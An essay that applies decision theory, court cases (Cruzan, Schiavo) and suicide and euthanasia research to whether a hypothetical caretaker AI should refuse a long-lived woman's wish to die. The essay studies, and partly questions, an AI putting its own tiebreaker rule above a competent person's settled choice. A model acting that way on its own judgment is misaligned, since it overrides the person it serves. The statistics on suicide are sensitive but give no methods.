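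An AI can also make the year of waiting less bad. If it found Ilse new companions or work that made the year half as bad, waiting for a 4% chance would be worth −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, and waiting would be the better choice.

### When the AI doesn't know which extrapolation to trust

Burri's patient is unsure how the disease will develop but knows whose welfare is at stake and how to measure it. A caretaker AI might know exactly how Ilse's next century would go and still not know whether to judge it by the 45 extrapolations that favour living or the 55 that favour death, so it needs to learn which of them have authority.

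Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 45% chance that the extrapolations favouring life are the ones to follow. It can't put 45% into the formula as the chance of good news, because it may not find out which ones to follow. If it expects a 20% chance of finding out within a year, and will let Ilse die if it doesn't find out, the chance of good news is 0.45 × 0.2, or 9%, and waiting is worth −1 + 1.8 = +0.8. If the chance of finding out is only 5%, waiting is worth about −0.55. If the AI has no prospect of finding out, waiting is worth −1, however evenly the extrapolations are divided.

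Much of what the AI could learn about authority would come from its own work rather than from Ilse's life. It might discover that 30 of the 55 extrapolations relied on a faulty model of her memory, or that the split disappears when it varies the order of the arguments. If it can check such things in a week, the harm to her from waiting is about 0.02 instead of 1, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of good news is enough to justify the wait. The case for a short delay while the AI checks its work is therefore much stronger than the case for waiting another year.

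The cost and the gain may also be measured on different scales. The patient judges both by one set of values, within one life. In Ilse's case, the 20 comes from extrapolated selves who value a long future, while the 1 comes from a woman who doesn't want the year. If a gain of 20 to them is only 8 on her scale, waiting for a 10% chance of it is worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, and the AI should not wait. The AI could not find the right exchange rate by learning more about Ilse's future.

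Finally, the patient who decides to wait is risking their own time, whereas here the AI is uncertain and Ilse bears the consequences. The formula leaves out this difference because it adds up losses and gains regardless of who chose to accept them.

### Whether the extrapolations have already counted it

A fully informed Ilse knows that death is final, and she can do Burri's calculation with better figures than anyone else has. If 55 extrapolated Ilses did the calculation and still endorsed death, an AI that then adds value for keeping the choice open seems to count that value twice.

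This objection is correct about many kinds of news. If Ilse's friends may send a message next spring, an extrapolated Ilse who knows this has already considered what it might contain, so the AI should not count the possible message as an extra reason to overrule her.

But none of the extrapolations accounts for the AI's uncertainty about which of them to follow. Suppose that each of the 55 is certain that Ilse's life is complete, and each of the 45 is certain that it isn't. None of them sees any point in waiting for more information. But if the AI might soon find out which group to trust, waiting has a value that none of them has counted. Similarly, a judge who hears two expert witnesses has to allow for the possibility of believing the wrong one, even though each expert may have already allowed for their own margin of error.

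It seems like a good idea for the AI to tell every extrapolated Ilse about the 55 to 45 split and its own chances of learning more, then ask whether it should wait a year. If 75 of them said yes, the AI would have a clear answer about waiting and would not need a tiebreaker, even though they still disagreed about death. If the same 55 still said no, the AI would have less reason to add anything of its own. It would still have some reason, because each of the 55 would have judged the value of waiting by the standard that is in doubt. The reply to the double-counting objection therefore holds, but it supports adding only the value of what the AI may learn about authority, and only to the extent that the extrapolations haven't already taken it into account.

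### When the option to die later makes living worse

In Burri's model, being able to die later can only help, but Ponthiere argues in *Life as a Trust Game* that it can also make staying alive less attractive now. He treats a person's younger and older selves as two players. The younger self decides whether the older self will exist. If the older self does exist, the news is either good or bad, and after bad news the older self would prefer to die. The younger self has its own view of how that life should go, and may regard a later death as disloyal after all that the younger self has invested.

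Ponthiere gives one set of numbers for which this changes the decision. The chance of bad news is 75%, and the younger self values the outcomes as follows, with dying now set at 1:

| Outcome | Value to the younger self |
| --- | --- |
| Dying now | 1 |
| Living on, good news | 2 |
| Living on, bad news, older self stays alive | 1 |
| Living on, bad news, older self dies | 0.5 |

If the older self can die, the younger self expects it to do so after bad news. Living on is then worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, which is less than 1, so the younger self prefers to die now. If the older self can't die, living on is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, and the younger self prefers to live. With these values, the preference reverses in this way whenever the chance of bad news is between two thirds and certainty.

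The result requires a high chance of bad news, two selves who disagree about what to do after it, a younger self who does not trust the older one to respect its wishes, and no way to bind the older self in advance. If the younger self would rather the older one died than lived on in misery, the option to die later makes living more attractive, as Burri claims. Ponthiere's numbers therefore show that Burri's conclusion has exceptions, but not how common they are.

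Ilse could be one of them. She thinks of herself as someone who keeps promises, and if she died now, her work would be finished and her goodbyes said. If she joined the settlement and chose to die there a year later, she would leave neighbours who had come to rely on her. The AI can add a penalty for a later death to her calculation. With a 10% chance of good news, she has a 90% chance of incurring the penalty, so waiting is worth −1 + 2 − 0.9 × the penalty. If she minds a later death more than she minds about 1.1 unwanted years, waiting is no longer worthwhile.

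The AI could remove the penalty by promising never to let Ilse die, but then it could no longer correct its decision if keeping her alive turned out to be a mistake. It might be better to agree with her now on the terms of a later death, such as a year's notice to her neighbours. She would then see the later death as less of a betrayal, though the terms would also add to the drawbacks of waiting.

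Ponthiere notes that the disagreement can also be reversed, with a younger self who would want to die after bad news and an older self who would want to live. Ilse may fear that another thirty years would make her content with a life she now thinks is empty. Being able to die later would not protect her from this, because the later Ilse would not want to die. The AI would count her contentment as good news worth 20, although it is what she had hoped to avoid.

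## Counting the harms that cannot be undone on each side

The argument for the tiebreaker treats only a mistaken death as permanent, but keeping Ilse alive for a year she didn't want can't be undone either. In 1990, American judges deciding the case of a woman who could no longer say what she wanted disagreed about whether only a mistaken death is permanent.

### Nancy Cruzan

In January 1983, Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car on a Missouri road. Paramedics restored her breathing and heartbeat, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and brain damage is generally permanent after six minutes. She entered a persistent vegetative state, in which a person has reflexes but shows no sign of significant thought, and received food and water through a surgically implanted tube.

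When it was clear that Cruzan had virtually no chance of recovering her mental faculties, her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding. The staff refused unless a court approved. A trial judge gave approval because Cruzan, at 25, had told a housemate that she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court reversed the decision because it did not consider the conversation "clear and convincing" evidence of her wishes.

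In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), five of the nine justices held that Missouri could demand such evidence. Chief Justice William Rehnquist explained that a standard of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake, and that Missouri could place more of the risk on those who wanted to end treatment. If a court wrongly continues treatment, a medical advance, new evidence of what the patient wanted, a change in the law, or the patient's unexpected death might still correct the mistake or lessen its effects, but a wrong decision to end treatment is "not susceptible of correction".

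Rehnquist's reasoning is very close to the tiebreaker's, but his list fits Ilse less well. She has no illness for medicine to cure, and a caretaker AI that keeps her healthy makes an unexpected death unlikely. That leaves new evidence about her wishes and a change in the AI's own rules.

William Brennan, one of the four who dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, answered that for the patient a mistake "in either direction is irrevocable". Wrongly continuing treatment prolongs a degraded existence and the family's suffering, and it distorts the memory that the patient leaves behind. Ending the treatment later does not undo any of this. Brennan also thought that new evidence was unlikely to appear, but later in 1990 new witnesses testified about Cruzan's wishes. A Missouri judge then allowed the removal of the tube, and she died that December, after years of treatment that the ruling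 could not undo.

Brennan also objected on practical grounds that Missouri required strong proof that Cruzan would have wanted to stop treatment but no proof that she would have wanted to continue. He argued that if the worry was that the court might hear only one side, it could appoint an independent guardian to look for more evidence instead of discounting the evidence it had. Similarly, a caretaker AI should probably investigate why Ilse's extrapolations disagree before it decides how strongly to favour one side.

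### Erring on the side of life

Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman, spent the last 15 years of her life in a persistent vegetative state. Her husband said she would not have wanted this. Her parents disputed both his claim and the diagnosis. President George W. Bush said of her case that it is "always wise to err on the side of life".

Merrell (2009), in *Erring on the side of life*, reconstructs the argument behind this remark with the example of a hunter, Hank, who sees something moving in a bush. It may be a deer, or it may be his friend Bobby. If Hank shoots Bobby, he can't reverse the mistake, but if he holds his fire and it was a deer, he can still shoot it afterwards. Applied to Schiavo, the argument runs roughly as follows:

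1. It is uncertain what Schiavo wanted and whether the diagnosis is right.
2. Something of very high value, her life, is at stake.
3. Removing the feeding tube has an irreversible result, and keeping it in does not.
4. When people are uncertain and so much is at stake, they should avoid the irreversible act.
5. So the tube should stay in.

Merrell rejects the third premise. Anyone uncertain about Schiavo's wishes has to admit that she may not have wanted to live like this. If she didn't, keeping her feeding tube in violated her self-determination the whole time, and taking it out later would not repair that. Merrell compares her to a prisoner cleared by DNA evidence after many years, whose release ends the injustice but does not give the years back.

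One might object that the prisoner knows what is happening and Schiavo probably did not. Merrell replies with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's argument that slander can harm someone's interest in their reputation even if they never hear of it or are already dead. Not everyone accepts that the dead can be harmed, but Ilse's case doesn't depend on it, because she is conscious throughout every year she doesn't want.

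Merrell shows that both choices can do permanent harm, but not that the harms are equal. If Hank hesitates, the deer may run off and he may never get another shot at it. That loss would also be permanent, but he should still hold his fire because Bobby's life is worth far more than a deer. A defender of the tiebreaker likewise has to compare what Ilse would lose through each mistake. Merrell adds that people who would choose death over a certain kind of life have already rejected the assumption that death is the greatest possible harm.

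### The presumption in favour of life

A defender could reply that the law leans towards life because the comparison has already been made. In *It is never lawful or ethical to withdraw life-sustaining treatment from patients*, Foster (2019) relies on a strong presumption in English law that life should continue. Evidence can in principle overturn the presumption, but Foster argues that it never does for people who have been unconscious or barely conscious for a long time, because doctors can't diagnose their condition with enough certainty to show that staying alive is against their interests. Even if a patient were certain never to regain consciousness, Foster adds, there may be more to human existence than consciousness, and nobody can know that continued life is not in the patient's interests.

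Wang (2020), in *Withdrawing treatment from patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness*, starts from the same uncertainty but reaches the opposite conclusion. On Wang's reading of two leading English cases, the law presumes against treating people without their consent, so continuing treatment, rather than stopping it, needs a justification. Wang calls this presumption a "tiebreaker", meaning that treatment should stop if the evidence is inconclusive.

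Foster replied, in an article with the same main title, that asking whether continued treatment is lawful only identifies the judge's task. The judge must still decide what is best for the patient, and the presumption in favour of life is part of how English law protects the right to life. Foster (2025), in *Making healthcare decisions for patients with a disorder of consciousness*, describes the presumption as a precautionary principle and denies that it is vitalism, the view that life must be preserved whatever its condition.

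The exchange suggests that uncertainty alone favours neither side. Foster points out that, for all anyone knows, such a patient may be enjoying an enhanced existence. But the patient could instead be having a terrible time. The presumption in favour of treatment turns this ignorance into a reason to treat, while Wang's presumption turns it into a reason to stop.

We therefore need some way to judge the presumptions themselves. *Default Positions in Clinical Ethics*, by Crutchfield, Gibb and Redinger, describes how defaults work in hospitals. Anyone who wants to depart from a default has to supply evidence, and how much they need depends on how serious a harm the default guards against. But some defaults are mere habits. At Crutchfield and colleagues' own hospital, for example, psychiatrists customarily assessed whether patients could make their own decisions, a practice the paper describes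 as poorly justified. A default in favour of life may well deserve a heavy burden of proof, but only if a mistaken death is much worse than a mistaken survival, and it would be circular to cite the default as evidence for that.

The legal presumption was also designed for people who can't speak for themselves. In *Cruzan* the justices assumed that a competent adult has a constitutional right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. Ilse has spoken for herself for twelve years, and how much authority this gives her is a separate question from how much harm each mistake does.

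### What unwanted survival takes for good

The most obvious permanent loss is time. If Ilse was right when she first asked to die, she has already lived twelve years against her will. Those years don't matter less to her than they would to a prisoner with forty left, even though she could live for thousands. The prisoner loses years he could have spent on something else, whereas Ilse's unwanted years are added to a life she thinks is complete, and having many more ahead doesn't make them easier to bear.

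Any suffering in those years also cannot be undone. Later happiness can sometimes make up for it, and if Ilse recovers her wish to live, she may decide that the bad years were worth it. But if keeping her alive was a mistake and the AI eventually lets her die, no later happiness will make up for them. The people the rule wrongly keeps alive are therefore the least likely to be compensated for their suffering.

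She may also lose the chance to die at a fitting point in her life. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has been 42 for three hundred years thanks to an elixir. Everything bores her, and she has become cold and indifferent. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams argues that categorical desires give people reason to go on living. These are desires, such as wanting to finish a piece of work, that do not depend on the assumption that the person will be alive anyway. He thinks anyone with a recognizable human character would run out of them in an endless life.

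On one reading of the essay, death can come too late as well as too early. Elina could once have died while she still cared about things. Her death three centuries later ended her boredom, but her coldness was already part of her life story. Justice Antonin Scalia, who voted with the majority in *Cruzan*, worried similarly about medicine's growing power to keep a body alive "longer than any reasonable person would want to inhabit it".

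For Ilse, the fitting time to die might be this year, with her work finished and her goodbyes said. If the AI keeps her alive for another thirty years, she can still die, but perhaps not in that way. But this loss is less certain than the others. A life can have more than one good ending, and she might reach another at the settlement. Some people also don't care about the shape of their life as a whole, so they lose nothing when the moment passes.

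The AI can find out how much this matters by asking the 55 extrapolated Ilses who endorse death why they do. If 50 of them mainly want relief from the sameness of her days, dying in five years would still give them most of what they want. But if 50 think that now is the right time to die, a five-year delay could make what they want impossible.

### Stopping a mistake and undoing it

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Can anyone stop it? |
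| --- | --- | --- |
| Years lived against her will | No | Yes, by letting her die |
| Suffering in those years | No | Yes, by relieving it or letting her die |
| Missing the fitting time to die | No | Not once the time has passed |
| A death she should not have had | No | No |

Nobody can undo any of these harms, so the tiebreaker cannot rest on the claim that only a mistaken death is irreversible. It can rest on the weaker claim that the AI can usually stop a mistaken survival but can never stop a mistaken death. Under this rule, the AI risks the mistake it can still stop. That is reasonable if a mistaken survival does less harm before the AI stops it than a mistaken death would, which depends on how quickly the AI acts.

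Suppose an AI cares for 1,000 people whose extrapolated preferences conflict, and death would be right for 500 of them and wrong for the other 500. If the AI follows whichever answer looks more likely, it wrongly lets 100 people die and wrongly keeps 100 alive. If it demands stronger evidence before letting anyone die, it wrongly lets 10 die and wrongly keeps 300 alive. As Brennan pointed out in *Cruzan*, a stricter standard reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Here it prevents 90 wrongful deaths and wrongly keeps 200 more people alive.

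If an unwanted year counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful death as 20, the 90 deaths would have added up to 1,800 units. The 200 extra survivals add up to only 200 if the AI corrects each of them after a year, but they reach 1,800 if it takes nine years, and the stricter standard then has no advantage. A Missouri court could expect a mistaken survival to end by itself eventually, but nobody in Ilse's world dies of old age, so the harm has no upper limit if the AI never corrects the mistake.

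To stop a mistake, the AI must also notice it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes how doctors can miss their errors when predicting whether coma patients will recover. If a prediction is too optimistic, the patient survives in a condition they would never have found acceptable, and everyone can see the error. If it is too pessimistic and the doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies as predicted, and nothing shows that the prediction was false. Doctors who see only the first kind of mistake have a strong motive to avoid it and may become more pessimistic. An AI that learned from its visible mistakes would likewise become too willing to let people die.

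This supports the tiebreaker, since keeping people alive lets the AI discover that it was wrong about them. But those people have to live through years of the mistake before the AI discovers it, and what it learns may mostly benefit others.

A decision to let someone die can also be reversed until the person dies. Merrell reports that doctors put Schiavo's feeding tube back twice after courts had allowed its removal, and that she died 13 days after they took it out for the third time. An AI could likewise agree to Ilse's death on a set date and leave both of them free to reconsider until then. This would give her some of the protection that the tiebreaker is meant to provide, but with a fixed wait instead of an open-ended one.

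### What it means for the AI to do nothing

The AI may not be able to avoid both mistakes by staying out of the matter. Arbital recommends something similar for CEV, saying that the AI "ought to ignore those places" where people's extrapolated wishes fail to agree. This works for pizza toppings because the diners still choose for themselves. But Arbital also considers it unhelpful to refuse any involvement with a person whose preferences are inconsistent, so ignoring a disagreement can't mean abandoning the person who has it.

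A caretaker AI is already maintaining people's bodies, and what happens when it does nothing depends on how much they need it:

| Ilse's situation | If the AI does nothing | What the AI must do to keep her alive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her body needs regular upkeep | She dies | Treat her against her will |
| Her body needs no upkeep, and she needs the AI's help to die | She lives | Refuse to help |
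| Her body needs no upkeep, and she can die without the AI's help | She can choose to die | Prevent her death |

Defining doing nothing as keeping the status quo is not much use for Ilse, whichever way the status quo is defined. Rehnquist called continued feeding the status quo. Brennan objected that this was true only because the state let hospitals continue feeding over the family's protests, and that without that interference the status quo would have been the natural result of the accident. If the baseline is what nature would do, Ilse would have died more than two hundred years ago, and so would almost everyone she knows. If it is whatever the machines are currently doing, then whoever installed them has settled the question in advance.

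The wording of the question can hide this choice. In Open Justice Court of Protection's *“He deserves a chance”?* (2022), an observer of an English hearing first describes the issue as whether to withdraw a patient's artificial feeding, then corrects this to whether the feeding should continue. After the correction, continuing the feeding, rather than stopping it, looks like the step that needs a reason.

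Scalia doubted that the distinction between acting and not acting mattered much. A parent who lets a baby starve can't excuse it by saying they did nothing, and a caretaker AI has a similar duty to the people who depend on it. But the baby hasn't asked the parent to stop feeding it, so the comparison shows that the AI is responsible for what follows when it withholds upkeep, not that it must provide upkeep to someone who refuses it. Scalia preferred to distinguish ordinary care from excessive care, and admitted that logic can't determine where one ends and the other begins. In a world where everyone has treatment against aging, Ilse's yearly dose would presumably count as ordinary care.

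It also seems wrong for the answer to depend on how the treatment works. If Ilse needs an injection every year, the AI would let her die by not giving the next one. If she has an implant that lasts a century, it would have to switch the implant off. Many ethicists consider withholding a treatment morally equivalent to withdrawing it. *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?* finds this too simple, but the difference it identifies depends on what people have already decided. In its example, doctors may go along with parents who favour one of their children if no fair process has yet decided who gets treatment, but may ignore the parents' preference once one has. By that reasoning, an earlier agreement between Ilse and the AI could matter a great deal, but the choice between an injection and an implant would not.

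The amount of force is a better basis for comparison. Sandra Day O'Connor, who also voted with the majority in *Cruzan*, wrote that treating unwilling adults necessarily involves some restraint and intrusion, and that such patients may feel captive to the machinery that keeps them alive. By this measure, refusing to help Ilse die is the mildest of the three. Giving her upkeep she rejects is worse, because it invades her body. Preventing her death could be worse still, since the AI might have to watch her constantly and restrict where she goes and whom she meets.

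However, refusing to help Ilse is mild only if she can get help elsewhere. If a caretaker AI controls all the medicine in her world, its refusal keeps her alive as surely as locking her in would. If another doctor could help her, the AI could refuse to take part and still leave the decision to her and the doctor.

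## Estimating how likely a person is to change their mind

The calculation for Ilse's next year assumed a 10% chance that she would recover her wish to live. If the harm and benefit of waiting stay the same, waiting stops being worthwhile when that chance falls below 5%. There have never been healthy people with indefinite lifespans, so we have no data on them. The closest evidence comes from research on people who survived a suicidal crisis, people dying of an illness, psychiatric patients who asked for euthanasia, and people who became severely disabled.

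The formula uses the chance that someone who wants to die will come to want to live within a year and keep wanting to, but this research rarely measures it. Researchers have mostly counted deaths, repeated attempts and withdrawn applications, or asked people to rate how they feel today. But a person can withdraw an application because the paperwork is too much for them, or stay alive for decades without being glad of it.

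### After a suicidal crisis

The best-known figures come from Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978), which traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. More than 26 years later on average, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had come to hospital after harming themselves. About 2% died by suicide within a year, and about 7% after more than nine years. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) reviewed 177 papers and put the one-year figure at 1.6%.

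Most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not go on to die by suicide, but the risk can persist for decades. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed patients for 37 years and found that suicides were still occurring almost four decades after the first attempt. It cites a common estimate that 10% to 15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by suicide, and notes that such lifetime estimates rest almost entirely on studies lasting ten years or less.

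These studies track survival, which is a poor measure of whether someone has changed their mind. *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* followed about 800 Swedish adults for six months after they had harmed themselves. Only 1.2% died by suicide, but 20.5% made at least one further attempt. Counting only deaths would therefore overstate how many had recovered. Even the other 79.5% may include people who still wanted to die but did not act on it.

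All the hospital studies leave out people who died at their first attempt. Those people may have been more determined than the survivors, which would make the survivors' later feelings weaker evidence of how they would have felt. Seiden's study partly avoids this problem because it followed people who were stopped before making an attempt, but people who hesitate are easier to stop, so its sample may also have been less determined.

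Still, there are good reasons to expect many people to change their minds after a crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* describes the suicidal impulse as often brief and likely to fade by itself, and notes that many suicidal people are ambivalent and hope that someone will intervene. If a third of the Swedish patients who made no further attempt still wanted to die after six months, about 53% of the whole group had changed their minds. If none of them did, the figure is about 80%. The one-third figure is a guess, but a range of 50% to 80% seems cautious enough for a short crisis, and even 50% is at least ten times the break-even chance.

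### The will to live from day to day

Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, in *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a scale from 0 to 100. Consecutive ratings usually differed by less than 10 points. But the average patient's largest change was 33 points within 12 hours and 68 points within 30 days.

*Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* repeated the exercise once a day for 30 days with 107 patients at three centres in Portugal and one in Spain. Some patients' ratings were fairly stable and others fluctuated a lot. The ratings correlated with every physical and psychological symptom the patients recorded, so at least some of the fluctuation probably reflected how ill they felt that day.

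A patient may also want to live and to die at the same time. In *Withstanding ambivalence is of particular importance*, palliative care specialists discuss people who say they want to die while asking for treatment that might cure them. It would be misleading to describe such a patient as changing their mind each time they mention the other wish.

An AI should not let someone die because of what they said on one bad day, or count one good day as a recovery. Suppose Ilse wants to live on one day in a hundred, at random. In 97% of years she would have at least one such day, and an AI that counted that day as a change of mind would put the chance of one at nearly 97% in the formula, even though she wanted to die on almost all the other days. The AI should look for a settled wish, one that stays the same over time, across moods and when fairly challenged. If it wouldn't believe Ilse's wish to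 die until she had held it for months, it should apply the same standard to a new wish to live.

We can't learn much from the cancer studies about how long that might take, because they lasted weeks and the patients were dying. Ilse also has no symptoms that could vary from day to day.

The real people closest to her in age are centenarians. *To Live or Die* compared people aged 100 and over who wanted to live longer with others who did not. Among those who did not, half were often or always in pain, compared with 23% of those who did, and 87.5% had no friend to confide in, compared with 43%. The study looked at each person once, so it doesn't show that a friend would have changed anyone's mind. Someone who wants to die may also drift away from their friends. Still, Ilse's oldest friends left ninety years ago, so it would make sense for the AI to look into her friendships before concluding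 that nothing can change her mind.

### Wishes that last for years

Ilse has wanted to die for twelve years, so she isn't very comparable to someone in a crisis. The Belgian study *Persons suffering from severe and persistent mental illness* distinguishes sudden suicidal states, set off by stressful events, from a persistent death wish, which is usually present or recurs for several years. Some psychiatric patients have both. In Dutch interviews, people with persistent death wishes described these wishes as stable and well considered, but their suicidal episodes as a loss of control.

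The largest body of evidence on long-standing wishes comes from the Netherlands, where a doctor may legally end the life of a patient whose suffering, physical or psychiatric, is unbearable and has no prospect of improving. Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a specialist centre in The Hague, assesses most of the psychiatric requests. *Patients requesting and receiving euthanasia for psychiatric disorders in the Netherlands* (Kammeraat, van Rooijen and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,122 psychiatric patients who applied there between 2012 and 2018, based on their files. Most had been in psychiatric treatment for more than ten years.

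| What happened to the request | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The centre rejected it | 653 | 58.2% |
| The patient withdrew it and no longer wanted to die | 84 | 7.5% |
| The patient withdrew it to continue treatment | 82 | 7.3% |
| The patient withdrew it for another reason or gave none | 83 | 7.4% |
| The centre granted it | 154 | 13.7% |
| The patient died by suicide first | 41 | 3.7% |
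| The patient died of natural causes first | 25 | 2.2% |

Of these patients, 249 (22%) withdrew, but not all of them had clearly changed their minds. Only a third said they no longer wanted to die. The 82 who chose more treatment were willing to go on living for now, and some may have recovered later, though the files don't show it. Another 21 left because the procedure took too long, which is little evidence that they had come to want to live.

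The 7.5% could also be too low, because most of the files end with a rejection and some of those 653 patients may have changed their minds afterwards. *Wish for euthanasia persists for at least one year* (Van den Ende, Bunge and van de Vathorst, 2021) followed 66 people for a year after the centre had turned them down. As the title indicates, the wish tended to last. This study's design is the most relevant to Ilse's case, because the participants wanted to die, were refused euthanasia, and lived on. But 66 people are too few to estimate a small percentage precisely. If three of 66 people changed their minds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

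Withdrawals are much more common among the young. *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People* (Schweren, Rasing and colleagues, 2025) examined 397 applications from 353 people under 24. Applicants withdrew 47% of the applications, more than half of those before completing them. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from finding out why, and the closed files did not reliably record whether any of these people later died by suicide. Since 39 of the 353 people applied more than once, the end of an application did not always mean that the person had stopped wanting to die.

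The newest Dutch figures raise the same difficulty. According to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld*, staff telephoned 352 young applicants in 2025 to discuss their requests, and 95 (27%) withdrew. Some of the 95 may have withdrawn only because they learned that the centre couldn't help them. Many young applicants did not meet its conditions, and some had been out of contact with mental health services for more than a year. The centre leaves these withdrawals out of its annual totals of 881 psychiatric requests and 125 granted, so a withdrawal rate calculated from those totals will be too low.

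### When permission changes the wish

Some people who ask to die postpone it or change their minds once they know they have the option. *Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients* (Thienpont, Verhofstadt and colleagues, 2015) reported on 100 psychiatric patients who had requested euthanasia. Doctors approved 48 of the requests and carried out 35. Of the 13 other patients whose requests were approved, eight postponed or cancelled the procedure because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living.

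Last-minute reversals seem to be rarer in the Netherlands. Kammeraat and colleagues found only three patients who withdrew just before the planned date, compared with 154 who went ahead. That may be because a full assessment takes about two years on average, and many patients with doubts have already withdrawn by then. Seven patients withdrew because they felt that someone had finally recognised their wish to die, and many of those who withdrew had benefited from talking openly about death, which agrees with the Belgian findings. The centre also tells patients that it may still grant their request if they try another treatment and it fails, so they have less to lose by trying.

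Official figures from Oregon, where doctors may prescribe lethal medication to adults expected to die within six months, also show that many people who get permission don't use it. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) counts 637 people who received a prescription in 2025. Of these, 358 (56%) used it and 100 (16%) died of other causes without using it. The authority did not yet know what the remaining 179 had done, so the share who never use their prescription is between 16% and 44%. Since the law passed in 1997, 67% of recipients have used theirs.

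We can't read any of these percentages as a rate of changed minds. Some people may have become too ill to use the prescription or died sooner than they expected, and others may have wanted it only in case their suffering became unbearable. Someone who hasn't used a prescription yet may also still do so, since 42 people in 2025 used one from an earlier year. And everyone in the Oregon figures was already dying, so their decisions lacked the part that matters most for Ilse.

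Still, the Belgian patients show that the chance of a change of mind can depend on how others respond to the request. If an AI bases Ilse's 10% on people who have permission to die, it can't rely on that figure while refusing her permission. Being able to die later apparently made staying alive more attractive to eight of the 48 approved patients, although Ponthiere argued that it can have the opposite effect. If Ilse is like those eight, a credible promise that she may die in a year could raise her chance of wanting to live, and a flat refusal could lower it.

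### Getting used to a worse life

People often predict badly how they would feel about a disability. In *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency staff whether they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury. 18% thought they would, but 92% of a comparison group with such injuries were glad to be alive. This is one of the few results about whether people are glad to be alive, rather than just whether they are alive. However, it compares different people, and those who had died since their injury could not answer.

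In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Lucas used two large surveys that questioned the same people every year. In the German survey, 679 people became disabled during the study, and their answers covered about seven years before the disability and seven years after. Their happiness fell considerably and recovered little. In the British survey, 272 people showed much the same pattern. The two papers are consistent, since a person can be less happy than before and still be very glad to be alive.

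When people do adapt, a higher rating on a questionnaire doesn't by itself show why. A man who loses the use of his legs may discover that most of what he loved never depended on walking, which he could not easily have known beforehand. Or he may have come to expect less, so that he now calls a life good which he would once have called barely tolerable.

An AI could look for a shift in standards with a technique that survey researchers already use. It would ask Ilse to rate short descriptions of other people's lives, and to rate the same descriptions again ten years later. Suppose she rates her own life 3 out of 10 at first and 7 later. If her ratings of the other lives have also risen by about 4 points, she is probably using a more generous scale. If they haven't changed, either her life has improved or she has found something in it that she had overlooked. The test can't determine which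 standard is right, and the later one might be, because some people become wiser by expecting less.

Adaptation may matter less for Ilse than for someone newly injured. After a sudden loss, a person has to imagine a life they have never lived and has good reason to distrust their first impression of it. Ilse knows her life well, and twelve years should have been long enough to get used to it. The disability research would support waiting if she asked to die a month after a disaster. It could also support a trial period at the settlement, since she might misjudge life there as badly as the emergency staff misjudged life with an injury.

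### A range for Ilse

The Dutch files allow a rough estimate for long-standing wishes. If 84 of 1,122 patients stopped wanting to die over about two years, the rate was 3.8% a year. Some of them probably changed back, and if half did, the rate falls to about 2%. For a high estimate, we could leave out all 653 patients whom the centre rejected, because many of them had little time to change their minds before their files closed. That leaves 84 of 469, which is 18% over two years, or a little over 9% a year. I would therefore put the rate for these patients at roughly 2% to 10% a year, and probably in the lower half of that range, because the follow-up of people whom the centre had turned down found that the wish tended to last.

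Ilse's history is evidence too. If her chance of changing her mind had been 10% in each of the past twelve years, there was only a 28% chance that she would still be asking to die. If it had been 4% a year, there was a 61% chance. Suppose the AI had thought both rates equally likely at the start. After twelve years it should put about 32% on the higher rate and 68% on the lower one, which gives an average chance of 5.9% for the coming year. Waiting is then worth −1 + 20 × 0.059, or about +0.18.

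That margin is very small. If the lower rate were 2% instead of 4%, the same reasoning would give 4.1%, and waiting would be worth about −0.18. Even with the more favourable pair of rates, the average falls to 5% once she has been asking for 25 years. People who are likely to change their minds tend to do so early, so the longer a wish has lasted, the less an AI should expect it to change.

Ilse also differs from the patients in ways that could make her either less or more likely to change her mind. She has no depression to treat, and new treatment was one of the main hopes the Dutch doctors could offer. But a caretaker AI could offer her things no hospital can, such as a new settlement or a century of study, and these might help if she is bored rather than ill. I don't see how to work out the net effect from any existing study. Widening the range to between 1% and 15% is a guess, but it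 seems more honest than keeping the patients' range for someone so unlike them.

| Case | Chance of wanting to live within a year | Value of waiting (cost 1, gain 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short crisis | 50% to 80% | +9 to +15 |
| Psychiatric patient with a long-standing wish | 2% to 10% | −0.6 to +1 |
| Ilse | 1% to 15% | −0.8 to +2 |

A 10% chance of a change of mind is possible, but about 5% is easier to defend as a best estimate. With a loss of 1 from waiting and a gain of 20 if the person changes their mind, 5% is also the break-even point, so the human evidence doesn't settle whether the AI should wait. The evidence clearly favors waiting when a person is in crisis, and a few weeks might be enough. A designer who used figures from people in crisis to justify the tiebreaker, and then applied it to Ilse, would overstate her chance of changing her mind by a factor of about ten.

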